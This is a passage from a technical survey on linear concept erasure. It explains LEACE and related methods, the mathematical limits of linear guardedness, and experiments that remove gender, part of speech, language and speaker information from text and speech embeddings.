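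LEACE can make an individual embedding longer, as it does with (1, 0), but it shortens embeddings on average. Their mean squared distance from the overall mean always falls by exactly the mean squared distance LEACE moves them. In this example it falls from 3 to 2. Orthogonal projection lowers that figure to 1 because it also discards the part of x₂ that came from x₁.

### When the tilt makes a difference

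Both edited versions in the table contain only x₁, so a linear classifier trained on either would do equally well. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) proved this in general in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*. LEACE, SAL and mean projection all delete the same directions, the column space of Σxz, and differ only in the subspace onto which they project, so an invertible linear map converts the output of one into the output of another. A new linear classifier trained on the edited embeddings therefore makes the same predictions for all three erasers, provided that training uses no regularisation and the loss has a unique minimum.

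The equivalence fails in two common situations, when the classifier is regularised and when the network is frozen. Regularisation penalises large weights, so rescaling the embeddings can change the trained classifier. A frozen network cannot adapt its weights. In the example, a frozen layer that uses only the second component would receive 0 after orthogonal projection but x₁ after LEACE. Tests of whether a speech recogniser uses gender depend on a frozen network, so LEACE's smaller edit is useful there. It matters less when the only goal is to train a fair linear classifier.

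The tilt disappears when the embeddings are white. Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) proved in *MidSteer* that projecting out the difference of means is the same as LEACE if the embeddings have zero mean, variance 1 in every direction and no correlations. When the embeddings vary much more along some directions than others, the two edits generally differ.

### Using the label during erasure

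LEACE uses labels only for fitting, and afterwards it can edit recordings whose speaker or gender nobody has labelled. If the label of every recording is known, a smaller edit is possible. EleutherAI's post derives it under the name oracle LEACE:

X′ = X − ΣxzΣzz⁺(Z − E[Z]),

where Σzz is the covariance matrix of the labels. This is a linear regression run backwards. It predicts the embedding from the label, keeps the residual and adds the overall mean. For one-hot labels the operation amounts to subtracting the mean of the recording's own class and adding the overall mean.

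When two classes are equally common, oracle LEACE moves each class half of δ towards the other. In the earlier example, speaker A's dots were centred on (3, 2) and speaker B's on (1, 1). Oracle LEACE shifts A's dots by (−1, −0.5) and B's by (1, 0.5), so both clouds are then centred on (2, 1.5). Neither cloud becomes flat, and the average squared movement is 1.25.

A second post from EleutherAI considers an eraser that can be any function of the embedding but does not use the label. The optimal eraser depends on the probability of each class given the embedding, which is hard to estimate in hundreds of dimensions. EleutherAI suggests training a neural network to estimate it.

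For a concept with two classes, the three erasers have a common form. Each one moves the embedding along σ = Cov(X, Z) by an amount that depends on a guess g at the label:

r = x − σ · (g − E[Z]) / Var(g).

For LEACE, g is the best linear guess of the label from the embedding. The free-form eraser uses the label's true probability given the embedding, and the oracle uses the label itself. The average squared movement is ‖σ‖²/Var(g), so a better guess, which varies more, allows a smaller edit. If a linear regression explains 90% of the variance in the label, the oracle's average squared movement is only 10% below that of LEACE. Knowing the labels therefore makes the edit only slightly smaller when a concept is easy to predict linearly, as gender often is in speech embeddings.

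The oracle's edit depends on the true label, so it risks adding information about the label to the embedding. Suppose a component is either 0 or 1, and equals 1 for a quarter of the recordings in class 0 and three quarters of those in class 1. Guessing the class from this component is right 75% of the time. The class means are 0.25 and 0.75, so the oracle adds 0.25 to the recordings of class 0 and subtracts 0.25 from those of class 1. The component is then 0.25 or 1.25 in class 0, and −0.25 or 0.75 in class 1. Both means are 0.5, as required, but the component's value now identifies the class every time.

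EleutherAI saw this in preliminary experiments, where deep networks trained from scratch on the edited data often predicted the concept better than networks trained on the original data. It therefore recommends the oracle mainly for frozen networks, which cannot learn to use such traces. LEACE is a fixed function of the embedding, so it cannot add information about the concept.

### Concepts that are numbers

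Loudness and reverberation time are numbers, not classes. The LEACE formula still works when Z holds one or more numbers, but the guarantee then covers only squared error and not other convex losses, such as absolute error. Compared with always guessing the average, the best linear predictor of a number Z reduces the squared error by ΣzxΣxx⁺Σxz, where Σzx is the transpose of Σxz. This reduction is zero exactly when the covariance Σxz is zero, so after erasure no linear predictor can have a lower squared error than the average guess.

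Removing loudness takes away at most one direction from the 512-dimensional CLAP embedding. But zero covariance only rules out a linear trend. Suppose the distribution of loudness is symmetric about its mean, and one component is 1 for very quiet and very loud clips, in equal numbers, and 0 for all others. Its covariance with loudness is zero, so LEACE does not remove it, and a linear classifier can still use it to distinguish extreme clips from ordinary ones.

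Dividing loudness into five bands and treating the bands as classes would give stronger protection. The mean embedding would then have to be the same in every band, so the component in the example would have to change. Erasure would remove up to four directions instead of one, and differences in loudness within a band could remain.

### Which data the guarantee covers

The theorem is about expectations over a distribution, but in practice LEACE uses averages over the recordings it was fitted on. As He and colleagues point out, the guarantee then holds for that sample and does not automatically extend to new data. On the fitting sample, a logistic regression trained to the lowest possible loss will output a constant and have an AUROC of exactly 0.5. This is a useful check that the software works, but it does not measure leakage on other recordings. Class means in new recordings will differ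 at least slightly from those in the sample, and a speaker who was absent during fitting had no influence on the formula.

A change in class proportions alone is harmless. If the new data contain a higher proportion of women than the fitting data, but the embeddings of women and of men are each distributed as before, the two class means remain equal after erasure.

With audio, the guarantee also depends on whether the eraser is fitted on frame embeddings or on pooled embeddings, one per recording. Fitting on frames equalises the class means over frames, in which longer recordings carry more weight. The class means of the pooled embeddings weight every recording equally, so they can still differ if recordings vary in length. Fitting the eraser on the same kind of embedding that the probe will use avoids this mismatch.

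### Linear predictors only

Classes with equal means can still differ in spread. If a component is −1 or 1 equally often for speaker A, and −2 or 2 equally often for speaker B, both means are 0, but squaring the component separates the speakers perfectly. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (Quirke and Belrose, 2025) extended the theorem to polynomial predictors. No polynomial of degree N can beat a constant guess if the average of every product of up to N components is the same for every class. For degree 2, this condition requires the classes to have equal means and covariance matrices. The proof resembles the linear one, because a polynomial is a linear function of those products.

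The linear guarantee extends to probes of any kind when the embeddings of both classes follow normal distributions with the same covariance matrix. The classes then differ only in their means, so making the means equal makes the distributions identical. *Measurement-Gated Provenance Attenuation for Frozen EEG Representations* (2026), which concerns recordings of brain activity, uses this fact to show that, under these conditions, an affine map completely erases the recording's source if and only if it makes the two means equal. Speaker embeddings would have to meet the same conditions for LEACE to provide this protection, and two voices that vary by different amounts violate them.

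A linear layer can also leak the concept if a decision follows it. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* gives an example in which diagonally opposite quadrants of a plane belong to the same class. Suppose class 1 lies around (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and class 0 around (1, −1) and (−1, 1), with all four groups equally common. Both class means are (0, 0), but a linear classifier with four output labels can still identify the quadrant, which determines the class. The theorem does not apply to the chosen label because picking the label with the highest score is a nonlinear step.

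The same paper tested this on BERT embeddings of biographies after RLACE had removed gender. The researchers trained classifiers to leak gender through their predicted labels, and with four to eight labels these classifiers recovered almost all of it. With two labels, the paper proves that little can leak, under certain assumptions about the classifier. A speech recogniser chooses among dozens of characters or phones for each frame, so its choices could depend on gender even if its output layer is linear and receives linearly guarded input. Because the classifiers in the experiment were trained to leak gender, the results do not show how often ordinary classifiers do so.

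### Convex losses and accuracy

As in the earlier example with one outlying dot, equal means do not limit how accurate a linear probe can be. Suppose an embedding has a single component and the two classes are equally common. In class 1 the component equals +1 with probability 3/4 and −3 with probability 1/4. In class 0 it equals −1 with probability 3/4 and +3 with probability 1/4. The mean of class 1 is 0.75 − 0.75 = 0, and the mean of class 0 is also 0, so the embedding linearly guards the class.

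Logistic regression fits a constant to these data. If its score for class 1 is wx, the expected loss is

(3/4) log(1 + e^(−w)) + (1/4) log(1 + e^(3w)).

This loss equals log 2, or 0.693, at w = 0, where its slope is −3/8 + 3/8 = 0. At w = 0.5 it has risen to 0.781. A positive weight slightly lowers the loss on the three quarters of recordings that the model gets right, but the rest lie three times as far from zero on the wrong side, and their loss increases by more. Yet the rule "choose class 1 if x is positive" is right 75% of the time.

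The gap grows as the outliers become rarer and more extreme. If class 1 equals +1 in 99% of cases and −99 in the other 1%, and class 0 is again the mirror image, both means are still 0 but the same rule is right 99% of the time. A linear threshold's accuracy can therefore be arbitrarily close to 100% even when the class means are equal.

AUROC does not fully solve this problem because, as He and colleagues note, a linear score can have an AUROC other than 0.5 when the class means are equal. In the 75% example, using x itself as the score gives an AUROC of 9/16, or about 0.56. A probe trained with cross-entropy on the fitting data would not find this score, but one trained to maximise accuracy or ranking directly might.

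Haghighatkhah and colleagues defined linear guarding by accuracy, requiring that no linear classifier do significantly better than always choosing the majority class. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* defines loss-based and accuracy-based versions separately. A classifier that always gives the correct class a probability of 0.501 is never wrong, but its loss is almost the same as a coin flip's. A probe can therefore have high accuracy on new recordings even when its loss suggests that the information has been erased.

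Real embeddings may not behave like these constructed examples. On the word vectors from the INLP experiments, a single mean projection brought a linear classifier close to chance. To find out whether a particular set of speech embeddings contains enough outliers to matter, one has to train a probe for accuracy and measure how accurate it is.

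## The first experiments and erasure at every layer

Belrose and colleagues trained such probes on text, not audio. In *LEACE* they also measured how much an edit harms other information and how a network behaves when given edited embeddings, neither of which the proof covers.

### Gender in short biographies

Belrose and colleagues first tested LEACE on BERT embeddings of biographies, as earlier work had done with RLACE. After LEACE removed one direction, logistic regression could predict gender only at chance level. A classifier that predicted each person's profession was 77.3% accurate on the edited embeddings, compared with 79.3% on the originals.

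They measured bias as the gap between women and men in the true positive rate, which for nurses is the share of actual nurses whom the classifier labels as nurses. Combined over all professions, this gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When they refitted the profession classifier on the edited embeddings, accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the gap rose to 0.158, which undid about two thirds of the improvement in fairness.

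This rebound is compatible with the theorem. Guardedness requires the average embedding to be the same for all women as for all men, while the true positive rate compares women and men within one profession. Suppose half the women in a dataset are nurses but only a tenth of the men, and some weighted sum of the embedding averages 1 for nurses and 0 for everyone else, whatever their gender. The sum then averages 0.5 for women and 0.1 for men, which violates guardedness. After erasure, a weighted sum can still separate nurses from everyone else on average only if its average differs between women and men among nurses, among everyone else, or both. A classifier refitted to separate the professions may therefore introduce such differences.

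A classifier's choice of the highest-scoring profession can also leak gender. In *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, classifiers trained only to tell two professions apart leaked much less about gender, on average over 15 pairs of professions, than classifiers trained to reveal it. More can leak when there are more than two professions.

Holstege and colleagues proved that the methods are equivalent after refitting, so mean projection would probably not have prevented the rebound. Anyone who erases gender for fairness should therefore measure the gap on the final classifier, after any refitting.

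### Part of speech with far fewer directions

LEACE differs more from INLP when the concept has many classes. To remove part of speech from BERT embeddings, INLP deleted 360 dimensions and LEACE deleted 17.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, tested whether the smaller edit gives clearer answers. They repeated the amnesic probing experiments on BERT, which had used INLP, and again compared each removal with the removal of equally many random directions. BERT predicted 94.1% of words correctly before any removal. Afterwards, its accuracy was:

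| Property removed | INLP | Random control for INLP | LEACE | Random control for LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation (41 classes) | 8.7% | 4.7% | 86.8% | 93.7% |
| Fine part of speech (45 classes) | 14.6% | 4.9% | 71.0% | 94.0% |
| Coarse part of speech (12 classes) | 73.0% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 94.0% |

INLP used 779, 765 and 240 projections for the three properties, in embeddings with 768 components. For grammatical relations and fine parts of speech, random projections lowered performance more than INLP did, so the drop under INLP doesn't show whether BERT uses these properties. With LEACE, removing the property always lowered performance more than removing random directions. For coarse parts of speech, the estimated drop from removing the property was 4 percentage points with LEACE, compared with 21 with INLP.

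When the researchers gave the removed labels back to the model, accuracy reached at least 96.6% for all three properties after LEACE. After INLP it reached only 87.1% for grammatical relations, so INLP had destroyed other useful information.

Mean projection passed the same controls. It lowered word prediction accuracy more than LEACE did, to between 65.4% and 86.9%, and changed the embeddings more. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues still recommend trying it first because it needs less computation. Their results come from single runs. After LEACE, a linear probe still identified grammatical relations with 14.3% accuracy, slightly above the 11.4% from always guessing the most common relation.

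### Concept scrubbing

Erasing a concept at one layer may not remove it from later layers. Suppose one component of an edited embedding is −1 or 1 for verbs and −2 or 2 for nouns, with both values equally likely in each case. Both averages are 0, as guardedness requires. If the next layer replaces negative numbers with zero, a common operation in neural networks, the averages become 0.5 for verbs and 1 for nouns. A linear probe can then detect the part of speech again.

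Belrose and colleagues therefore introduced concept scrubbing, which erases the concept from the input of every layer. It needs a sample of text with a label for each token (a word or part of a word) and works as follows:

1. Compute the embeddings that enter the first layer.
2. Fit LEACE on these embeddings and their labels, and store the resulting matrix and constant.
3. Apply this eraser to the embeddings.
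4. Run the layer on the edited embeddings to obtain the input of the next layer.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each remaining layer.

If Hₗ is the input of layer l, fₗ the layer itself and rₗ the eraser fitted on Hₗ, then

Hₗ₊₁ = fₗ(rₗ(Hₗ)).

Each eraser must be fitted with the earlier erasers active, because each edit changes the input of every later layer. It would be simpler to fit all the erasers at once on embeddings saved from a single run of the unedited network, but the guarantee would then hold only at the first layer. The eraser for layer 5, for example, would equalise the class means of the unedited network, not the means that reach layer 5 once erasers are active at layers 1 to 4. In the example with verbs and nouns, the difference between 0.5 and 1 depends on the values left by the earlier edit, so an eraser fitted on the unedited network could fail to remove it.

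Even when the erasers are fitted sequentially, each one guards only the input to its layer. The layer's nonlinear steps can still use differences in spread before the next eraser acts.

In *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, Kumon and Yanaka (2025) used scrubbing to find out how a small Transformer translates English sentences with structures absent from its training data. They extracted a subnetwork, a subset of the model's weights, that correctly translated 91.4% of new sentences in which a phrase such as "in the room" describes the indirect object. Scrubbing all information about where phrases begin and end lowered accuracy to almost zero. Scrubbing only the information about phrases that describe an indirect object lowered it much less, so the subnetwork seems to rely partly on a shortcut that doesn't use that information.

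Kumon and Yanaka also checked whether the erasure worked. After scrubbing, a linear probe labelled every word correctly in 0% of test sentences in almost all settings, and in 9.7% at most. This is a lenient test of the eraser, because a single wrong word counts as failure for the probe. Translating content words one by one, which requires no grammar, gives stronger evidence that the edit was precise. With the subnetwork's embeddings, accuracy on that task fell only from 87.9% to 83.8% when they scrubbed the phrase boundaries.

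Researchers have since scrubbed speech models in the same way, but Belrose and colleagues first applied the method to language models.

### What a language model loses without part of speech

Belrose and colleagues scrubbed part-of-speech information from several language models, including the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. They measured prediction in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of text using the model's predictions, where lower is better.

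| Edit at every layer of LLaMA 7B | Bits per byte |
|---|---|
| None | 0.69 |
| Random erasure | 0.69 |
| LEACE | 1.73 |
| SAL | 3.24 |

Predicting each token from its overall frequency alone, without context, would take 2.90 bits per byte. LLaMA does worse than that when scrubbed with SAL, but still makes considerable use of context when scrubbed with LEACE.

The random control removes as many directions as LEACE and has no measurable effect, so the number of deleted directions cannot explain the damage from LEACE. But the control does not match the size of LEACE's edit. A random direction usually contains only a small share of the embeddings' variance, while the directions associated with part of speech may contain much more.

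*Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses a stricter control, a random erasure that matches the LEACE edit in energy as well as number of directions. The study erased one concept at a time from BERT and measured how much closer this moved pairs of sentences that differ in little besides that concept. At layer 11, the distances shrank by about 10% for negation, 7% for sentiment and 3% for entailment (whether one sentence follows from another). The matched random edits changed them by about 0.1%, so the size of the edit does not explain the effect in BERT. However, the study failed 3 of its 11 checks that erasure affected only the intended concept. The LLaMA experiment had no energy-matched control.

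Neither control rules out damage to features that correlate with part of speech. The gap between LEACE and SAL shows how large such side effects can be. Both methods leave part of speech linearly guarded at every layer, but SAL raises the model's loss by 1.51 bits per byte more than LEACE does. Belrose and colleagues concluded that SAL harms more of the other information, and that an experiment with SAL alone would have exaggerated how much the model depends on part of speech. Some of LEACE's 1.04-bit increase may also come from damage to other information.

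The two methods can differ this much because the network is frozen. Holstege and colleagues found a similar difference when they erased gender stereotypes about professions from the last layer of Llama models but wanted to keep factual gender, such as the difference between "waiter" and "waitress". In the original Llama 2 7B, a one-unit rise in a word's factual score multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by 15.7. This factor fell to 12.1 after LEACE and 5.9 after SAL, although both removed most of the stereotype's influence. In Llama 3 8B, it fell from 19.0 to 7.7 after LEACE and 3.5 after SAL, so LEACE can also remove much of the information a user wants to keep.

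### Why embeddings can grow

Scrubbing with LEACE risks lengthening embeddings because its projection is oblique. SAL uses an orthogonal projection, which never lengthens a vector. For two classes and embeddings with mean zero, LEACE can lengthen an embedding by a factor of at most 1/cos θ, where θ is the angle between δ, the difference of the class means, and the regression weights w.

In the worked example with four points, this angle is 45 degrees and the maximum factor is about 1.41. The point (1, 0) is stretched by this factor when it moves to (1, 1). If ten layers in a row each stretched an embedding by this factor, it would be 32 times as long. The frozen layers would then receive numbers far outside the range they were trained on.

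LEACE shortens embeddings on average over the fitting data, so embeddings are more likely to grow when the covariance estimates are imprecise or when new embeddings differ from the fitting data. The layers between two erasers can also cause growth, since they may produce a larger output from an edited input.

The remedy in *LEACE* is to blend its own matrix with the orthogonal projection from SAL:

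P = αP_LEACE + (1 − α)P_SAL, with α between 0 and 1.

Both matrices send every column of the cross-covariance matrix to zero, so the blend does too, and the concept remains linearly guarded. A smaller α limits the growth but makes the edit larger. With α = 0.5, the point (1, 0) moves to (1, 0.5) instead of (1, 1). The average squared movement of the four points is then 1.25, compared with 1 for LEACE and 2 for SAL.

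### Removing source and language from document embeddings

Erasure can also improve embeddings for tasks that don't use a classifier. People who search or group documents often compare embeddings directly and treat nearby ones as similar in content. But if the collection mixes languages or sources, two texts may be close only because they are both in German or both from Twitter.

In *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025), Fan, Sachan and colleagues used LEACE to remove this information. One test was to match each of 2,048 summaries of Swiss court decisions, in German and Italian, to its counterpart in the other language among 3,808 documents. With the embedding model E5-large, the nearest document was the right one in 17.5% of cases before erasure and 82.6% after LEACE removed information about the language.

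All ten embedding models improved on this test. MiniLM gained the fewest percentage points, rising from 0.3% to 2.3%. Erasure can remove a language difference that hides similar content, but it cannot add knowledge of Italian that a model lacks.

Clustering also improved. Fan and colleagues clustered newspaper articles, summaries of congressional bills and executive orders, then calculated purity, the share of documents that belong to the most common topic in their cluster. After they erased the source, purity rose from 0.269 to 0.411 for MiniLM.

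The gains were larger when the unwanted information dominated the embeddings. In the search tests, the share of variance along the embeddings' main direction correlated at 0.79 with the percentage improvement. For German and French court summaries, this direction separated the two languages almost perfectly before erasure.

Fan and colleagues fitted the erasers on the same collections they then searched or clustered, so these gains do not show how well an eraser works on new documents from the same sources. They also applied two of the erasers to unrelated benchmarks for search and sentence similarity, and average performance did not fall. Erasure did not improve results for English news articles from dozens of outlets, many of which had only a few articles each. Fan and colleagues suggest merging similar outlets into broader categories before fitting the eraser.

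## Linear removal of speaker and recording information without LEACE, 2023 to 2025

In the year LEACE appeared, audio researchers were already using other linear methods to remove information from embeddings. Speech researchers were studying how a model arranges information about speakers and phones, and their findings led to a way to remove the speaker information. Music researchers wanted classifiers that still work on a different dataset. Neither group tested for linear guardedness, but we can use the null-space condition from *LEACE* to determine which of their methods achieve it. An affine eraser linearly guards a concept exactly when its matrix sends every column of the cross-covariance matrix to zero.

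### Speaker and phone subspaces from class averages

Liu and colleagues reasoned that speaker and phone vary independently, since anyone can say any sound. They expected an efficient model to encode the two along separate directions, at right angles to each other. They tested this in four steps:

1. Average all the frame embeddings of each speaker, which gives one vector per speaker.
2. Average all the frame embeddings of each phone in the same way.
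3. Apply principal component analysis (PCA) to each set of averages. PCA finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that has the most remaining variance, and so on.
4. Compare the speaker directions with the phone directions.

Naowarat and colleagues later called this way of finding a subspace "centroid principal component analysis" (CPCA). The averaging is necessary because PCA on the individual frames gave no clear pattern.

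The study used two contrastive predictive coding (CPC) models, CPC-big and CPC-small, and one autoregressive predictive coding (APC) model. All three learn by predicting upcoming frames from past ones. The CPC models learn to pick the true frame from a set of candidates, while APC learns to predict the frame's values. CPC-big and APC produce 512 numbers per frame, and CPC-small produces 256. The recordings came from the LibriSpeech development set and covered 39 phones and 40 speakers, with eight minutes of speech from each speaker.

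The average similarity of 0.13 mentioned earlier comes from CPC-big, where the highest similarity for a main speaker direction was 0.26. The average is close to chance, since a random direction in 512 dimensions has a similarity of roughly 0.1 with the closest of 39 others.

Liu and colleagues also averaged the frames for every combination of speaker and phone. Of the 13 directions along which these averages varied most, ten matched only phone directions, one matched only a speaker direction and two matched both. The two shared directions separated men from women but also carried some phonetic information, so removing gender may be the part of speaker removal most likely to damage phonetic information.

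### Collapsing the speaker subspace

To remove speaker information, Liu and colleagues projected out the speaker directions, a step they call collapsing the subspace. They then trained a linear probe to identify the speaker from a single frame. Random guessing among the 40 speakers would be right about 2.5% of the time.

| Speaker accuracy of the probe | CPC-big | CPC-small | APC |
|---|---|---|---|
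| Original embeddings | 99.6% | 89.8% | 84.5% |
| Mean of each speaker subtracted | 23.9% | 32.9% | 17.0% |
| All 40 speaker directions removed | 17.7% | 15.3% | 14.5% |
| Mean of each recording subtracted | 31.0% | 31.7% | 23.6% |
| Directions from 251 other speakers removed | 34.5% | 34.9% | 30.5% |

Removing all 40 directions hardly affected the phones. A linear probe's phone error on CPC-big rose only from 25.2% to 25.4%.

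A second test, ABX, needs no trained classifier. It compares the embeddings of three short sound sequences, two of the same type, such as "aba", and one of a different type, such as "apa". The error rate is how often one "aba" is closer to "apa" than to the other "aba". When the two matching sequences came from different speakers, removal lowered the error rate from 4.1% to 3.8% for CPC-big and from 8.1% to 6.7% for CPC-small. Erasure also helped with the court decisions in two languages, where the task was again to compare embeddings directly.

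This version meets the null-space condition. The 40 speaker directions span every difference between a speaker's mean and the overall mean, so removing them all leaves the speaker linearly guarded on the recordings used to compute the means. The resulting projection is the same as SAL's with every direction removed.

Even so, the probe was right six to seven times as often as chance. Liu and colleagues trained it on half of each speaker's recordings and tested it on the other half, so the speakers' means within each half were not exactly equal, but this probably doesn't explain the remaining accuracy. If a speaker's mean over both halves equals the overall mean, any offset in one half is matched by an opposite offset in the other, so a probe that relied on these offsets would tend to make mistakes in the test.

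A more likely explanation is that the probe, which picks the highest of 40 linear scores, can still use differences in spread between speakers after their means are made equal. Results from Liu and colleagues support this. After subtracting each speaker's mean, which also makes the means equal, they divided every component by its standard deviation for that speaker, and the probe's accuracy fell by a further 3 to 7 percentage points.

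### Speakers the subspace has not seen

Liu and colleagues concluded that their approach can also remove information about unseen speakers. They computed speaker directions from 251 other people and used the ABX error on the development set to choose how many to remove. They removed 57 directions from CPC-big, 36 from CPC-small and 30 from APC. The probe still identified the new speakers about a third of the time, so the method reduced speaker information but was far from removing it. Subtracting the mean of each recording, which needs no speaker labels, left slightly less speaker information.

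The case for removing speaker directions is stronger when the aim is to distinguish phones. On 40 further speakers who were not used to choose the number of directions, this lowered CPC-small's ABX error across speakers from 7.5% to 6.4%. Subtracting each recording's mean lowered it to 6.9%. Removing speaker directions also worked better for CPC-big, but subtracting the mean worked better for APC. Fixed directions can also be removed from live speech, whereas a recording's mean is known only after the recording ends.

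The null-space condition fails here for two reasons. Removing only the larger directions leaves small differences between the means of the 251 speakers, and a new speaker's mean can differ from theirs in a direction along which the 251 means do not vary. Removing more directions did not solve the problem. Beyond about 50 directions in CPC-big, the speaker probe got worse only slowly, while the ABX error began to rise. Naowarat and colleagues compared LEACE with CPCA and found that LEACE has similar trouble with new speakers.

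### How separate the two subspaces are in other models

Liu and colleagues had examined only models that predict future frames. *Orthogonality and isotropy of speaker and phonetic information in self-supervised speech representations* (Mohamed, Liu and colleagues, 2024) extended the analysis to HuBERT, wav2vec 2.0, data2vec and two versions of WavLM. It replaced the table of similarities between directions with a single number, the cumulative residual variance (CRV).

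To compute CRV, they remove the speaker directions one at a time, starting with the largest. After each removal, they record the share of variance among the phone averages that remains. They plot this share against the share of speaker variance removed so far, and CRV is the area under the curve. It equals 1 if the phone averages lose no variance.

Suppose the speaker averages have 75% of their variance along direction a and 25% along direction b. If the phone averages vary only along a, removing a eliminates all of that variation, and CRV is 0. If they vary only along b, they stay intact until b is removed, after 75% of the speaker variance is already gone, and CRV is 0.75. Overlap with a major speaker direction therefore lowers CRV more than overlap with a minor one.

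CRV can also compare a set of averages with itself to measure isotropy, or how evenly the averages spread over the available directions. The result is 0 if they all lie along one line and just under 0.5 if they vary equally in many directions.

All six trained models, including CPC-big, kept speakers and phones largely separate. In an untrained copy of CPC-big with random weights, the two largest speaker directions lay very close to the two largest phone directions, so having hundreds of dimensions does not by itself explain the separation, at least in that model. An untrained HuBERT, however, showed fairly high separation in its last layers, though less than the trained models, so part of the separation may come from the architecture.

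Mohamed and colleagues then tested whether phones are easier to recognise from layers with better separation. Across the layers of each Transformer model, the rank correlation between CRV and a linear probe's phone accuracy was between 0.54 and 0.78. It was 1.0 for CPC-big, which has fewer layers to compare. Isotropy of the phone averages was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.94 over all models and layers, including untrained ones. These correlations don't show that separation causes higher accuracy, because training could produce both.

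The pattern was weak for speakers. The isotropy of the speaker averages correlated significantly with speaker accuracy only in wav2vec 2.0 and data2vec. The isotropy of the individual frames was low everywhere and had no consistent relation to accuracy.

CRV measures overlap and removes nothing, so guardedness does not apply to it. It also gives no information about leakage. A high value predicts low interference, because removing the speaker directions will leave the phone averages nearly intact.

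The separation may be weaker for tone languages, in which pitch distinguishes words. *Analyzing the relationships between pretraining language, phonetic, tonal, and speaker information* applied the same measure to Mandarin, Vietnamese and Thai and found more overlap between speakers and tones than between speakers and phones. Since pitch also distinguishes speakers, removing speaker information from a model of Mandarin may damage the tones more than the phones.

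### Eta-WavLM: subtracting what a speaker embedding predicts

Class averages cover only the speakers in the fitting data. Ruggiero, Testa and colleagues (2025), in *Eta-WavLM*, avoided this limit by describing each speaker with numbers instead of a label. Their numbers come from ECAPA-TDNN, a network trained to recognise voices, which can produce a speaker embedding for anyone. They write each WavLM frame s as

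s = Aᵀd + b + η,

where d is the speaker embedding of the recording, A is a matrix, b is a constant vector and η is the remainder. Least squares finds the A and b that make the remainders as small as possible over the fitting data. To edit a new recording, they compute its speaker embedding, subtract Aᵀd + b from every frame and keep η.

They fitted A and b on the LibriSpeech training set, nearly 1,000 hours of speech, using 100 random frames from each recording. Each frame was a 1,024-dimensional vector from layer 15 of WavLM Large. Before fitting, they used PCA to reduce the speaker embedding from 192 dimensions to 128.

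Eta-WavLM's formula is almost the same as oracle LEACE's, with the speaker embedding in place of the label. Eta-WavLM does not add back the overall mean, so the two results differ only by a constant vector. Both methods need information about the concept every time they edit a recording, so Eta-WavLM has to run the speaker encoder alongside WavLM.

The null-space condition applies to edits that depend on the frame alone, so here one has to check the covariance itself. On the fitting data, regression makes the covariance between η and d exactly zero, so no linear predictor can estimate the speaker embedding from a frame with a lower squared error than a constant guess. Speaker identity is a separate concept, and it would be guarded only if every speaker's mean WavLM frame equalled the regression's prediction from that speaker's mean embedding. A regression with 128 inputs is unlikely to fit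 the means of all the speakers in such a large corpus exactly.

Ruggiero and colleagues tested the method on ten speakers from outside the fitting data. An SVM's accuracy at identifying them fell from 82.3% to 55.7%, compared with about 10% for guessing. They did not state whether the SVM was linear. In two-dimensional plots of recordings from five speakers, the speaker clusters disappeared after the edit. Such plots can make the removal look more complete than classifier accuracy does, and Ruggiero and colleagues acknowledge that traces of the speaker remain.

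The choice of speaker encoder made a large difference. With two other encoders, the SVM still reached about 66%. With all 192 numbers from ECAPA-TDNN, it reached 60.9%, a worse result than with 128, even though a regression with more inputs removes at least as much on the fitting data. The regression may have used the extra numbers to fit patterns that do not carry over to new speakers.

Ruggiero and colleagues also used the edited frames for voice conversion, which makes a recording sound as if another person had said the same words. They trained one system to produce each of two target voices, LJSpeech and Elliot Miller, and converted 60 recordings from 20 speakers.

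| | LJSpeech, WavLM | LJSpeech, Eta-WavLM | Elliot Miller, WavLM | Elliot Miller, Eta-WavLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word error rate | 4.56% | 3.81% | 5.14% | 4.64% |
| Similarity to target speaker | 89.5% | 92.5% | 86.2% | 89.3% |
| Similarity to original speaker | 52.8% | 47.6% | 54.3% | 48.3% |
| Listeners' quality rating (1 to 5) | 3.84 | 4.00 | 3.66 | 3.79 |

Eta-WavLM also had a lower word error rate than four other ways of suppressing the speaker. But the test was small. LibriSpeech recordings average about 20 words, so the 0.75 percentage point improvement for LJSpeech amounts to roughly nine words. Standardising each recording by its own mean and standard deviation achieved more than half of that improvement (a 4.13% error rate), but did not help with Elliot Miller.

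### What remains after a shift

Eta-WavLM subtracts the same vector from every frame of a recording, which leaves the differences between frames unchanged. In *LinearVC*, Kamper, van Niekerk and colleagues (2025) report experiments that indicate how much of a voice remains after such a shift. They paired each WavLM frame of one speaker with the most similar frame of a target speaker, then fitted a linear map from the first speaker's frames to the target's. A separate network converted the mapped frames to audio.

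Kamper and colleagues measured how well a speaker verification system could distinguish converted speech from real recordings of the target speaker. If the system could not tell them apart, its equal error rate, the error rate when false acceptances and false rejections are equally common, would be 50%. When they only shifted the frames by a constant, the rate was 7.7%, and the voice changed audibly but did not sound much like the target. The rate was 27.7% when they allowed only rotations and reflections, and 31.8% with an unrestricted linear map. The words remained equally intelligible in all three cases.

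The shift gives the converted frames the same mean as the target frames they were paired with, which is roughly what linear guardedness requires for these two speakers. The verification system could still easily tell converted speech from target speech. Some of what it detected may be flaws in the regenerated sound, but these affect all three conditions. The difference between 7.7% and 31.8% therefore suggests that much of a speaker's identity lies in how the frames are arranged around their mean.

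Kamper and colleagues also split the frames of several speakers into a shared part and an individual part. After matching frames with similar content, they approximated the frames of speaker k as Xₖ ≈ CSₖ, where C represents the content shared by all speakers and Sₖ is a matrix specific to speaker k. Multiplying the frames by the pseudo-inverse of Sₖ gives an estimate of C. If the approximation were exact, the matched frames of all speakers would become identical, and no probe of any kind could tell the speakers apart. Sixteen dimensions were enough to keep the words intelligible, but good voice conversion needed about 100.

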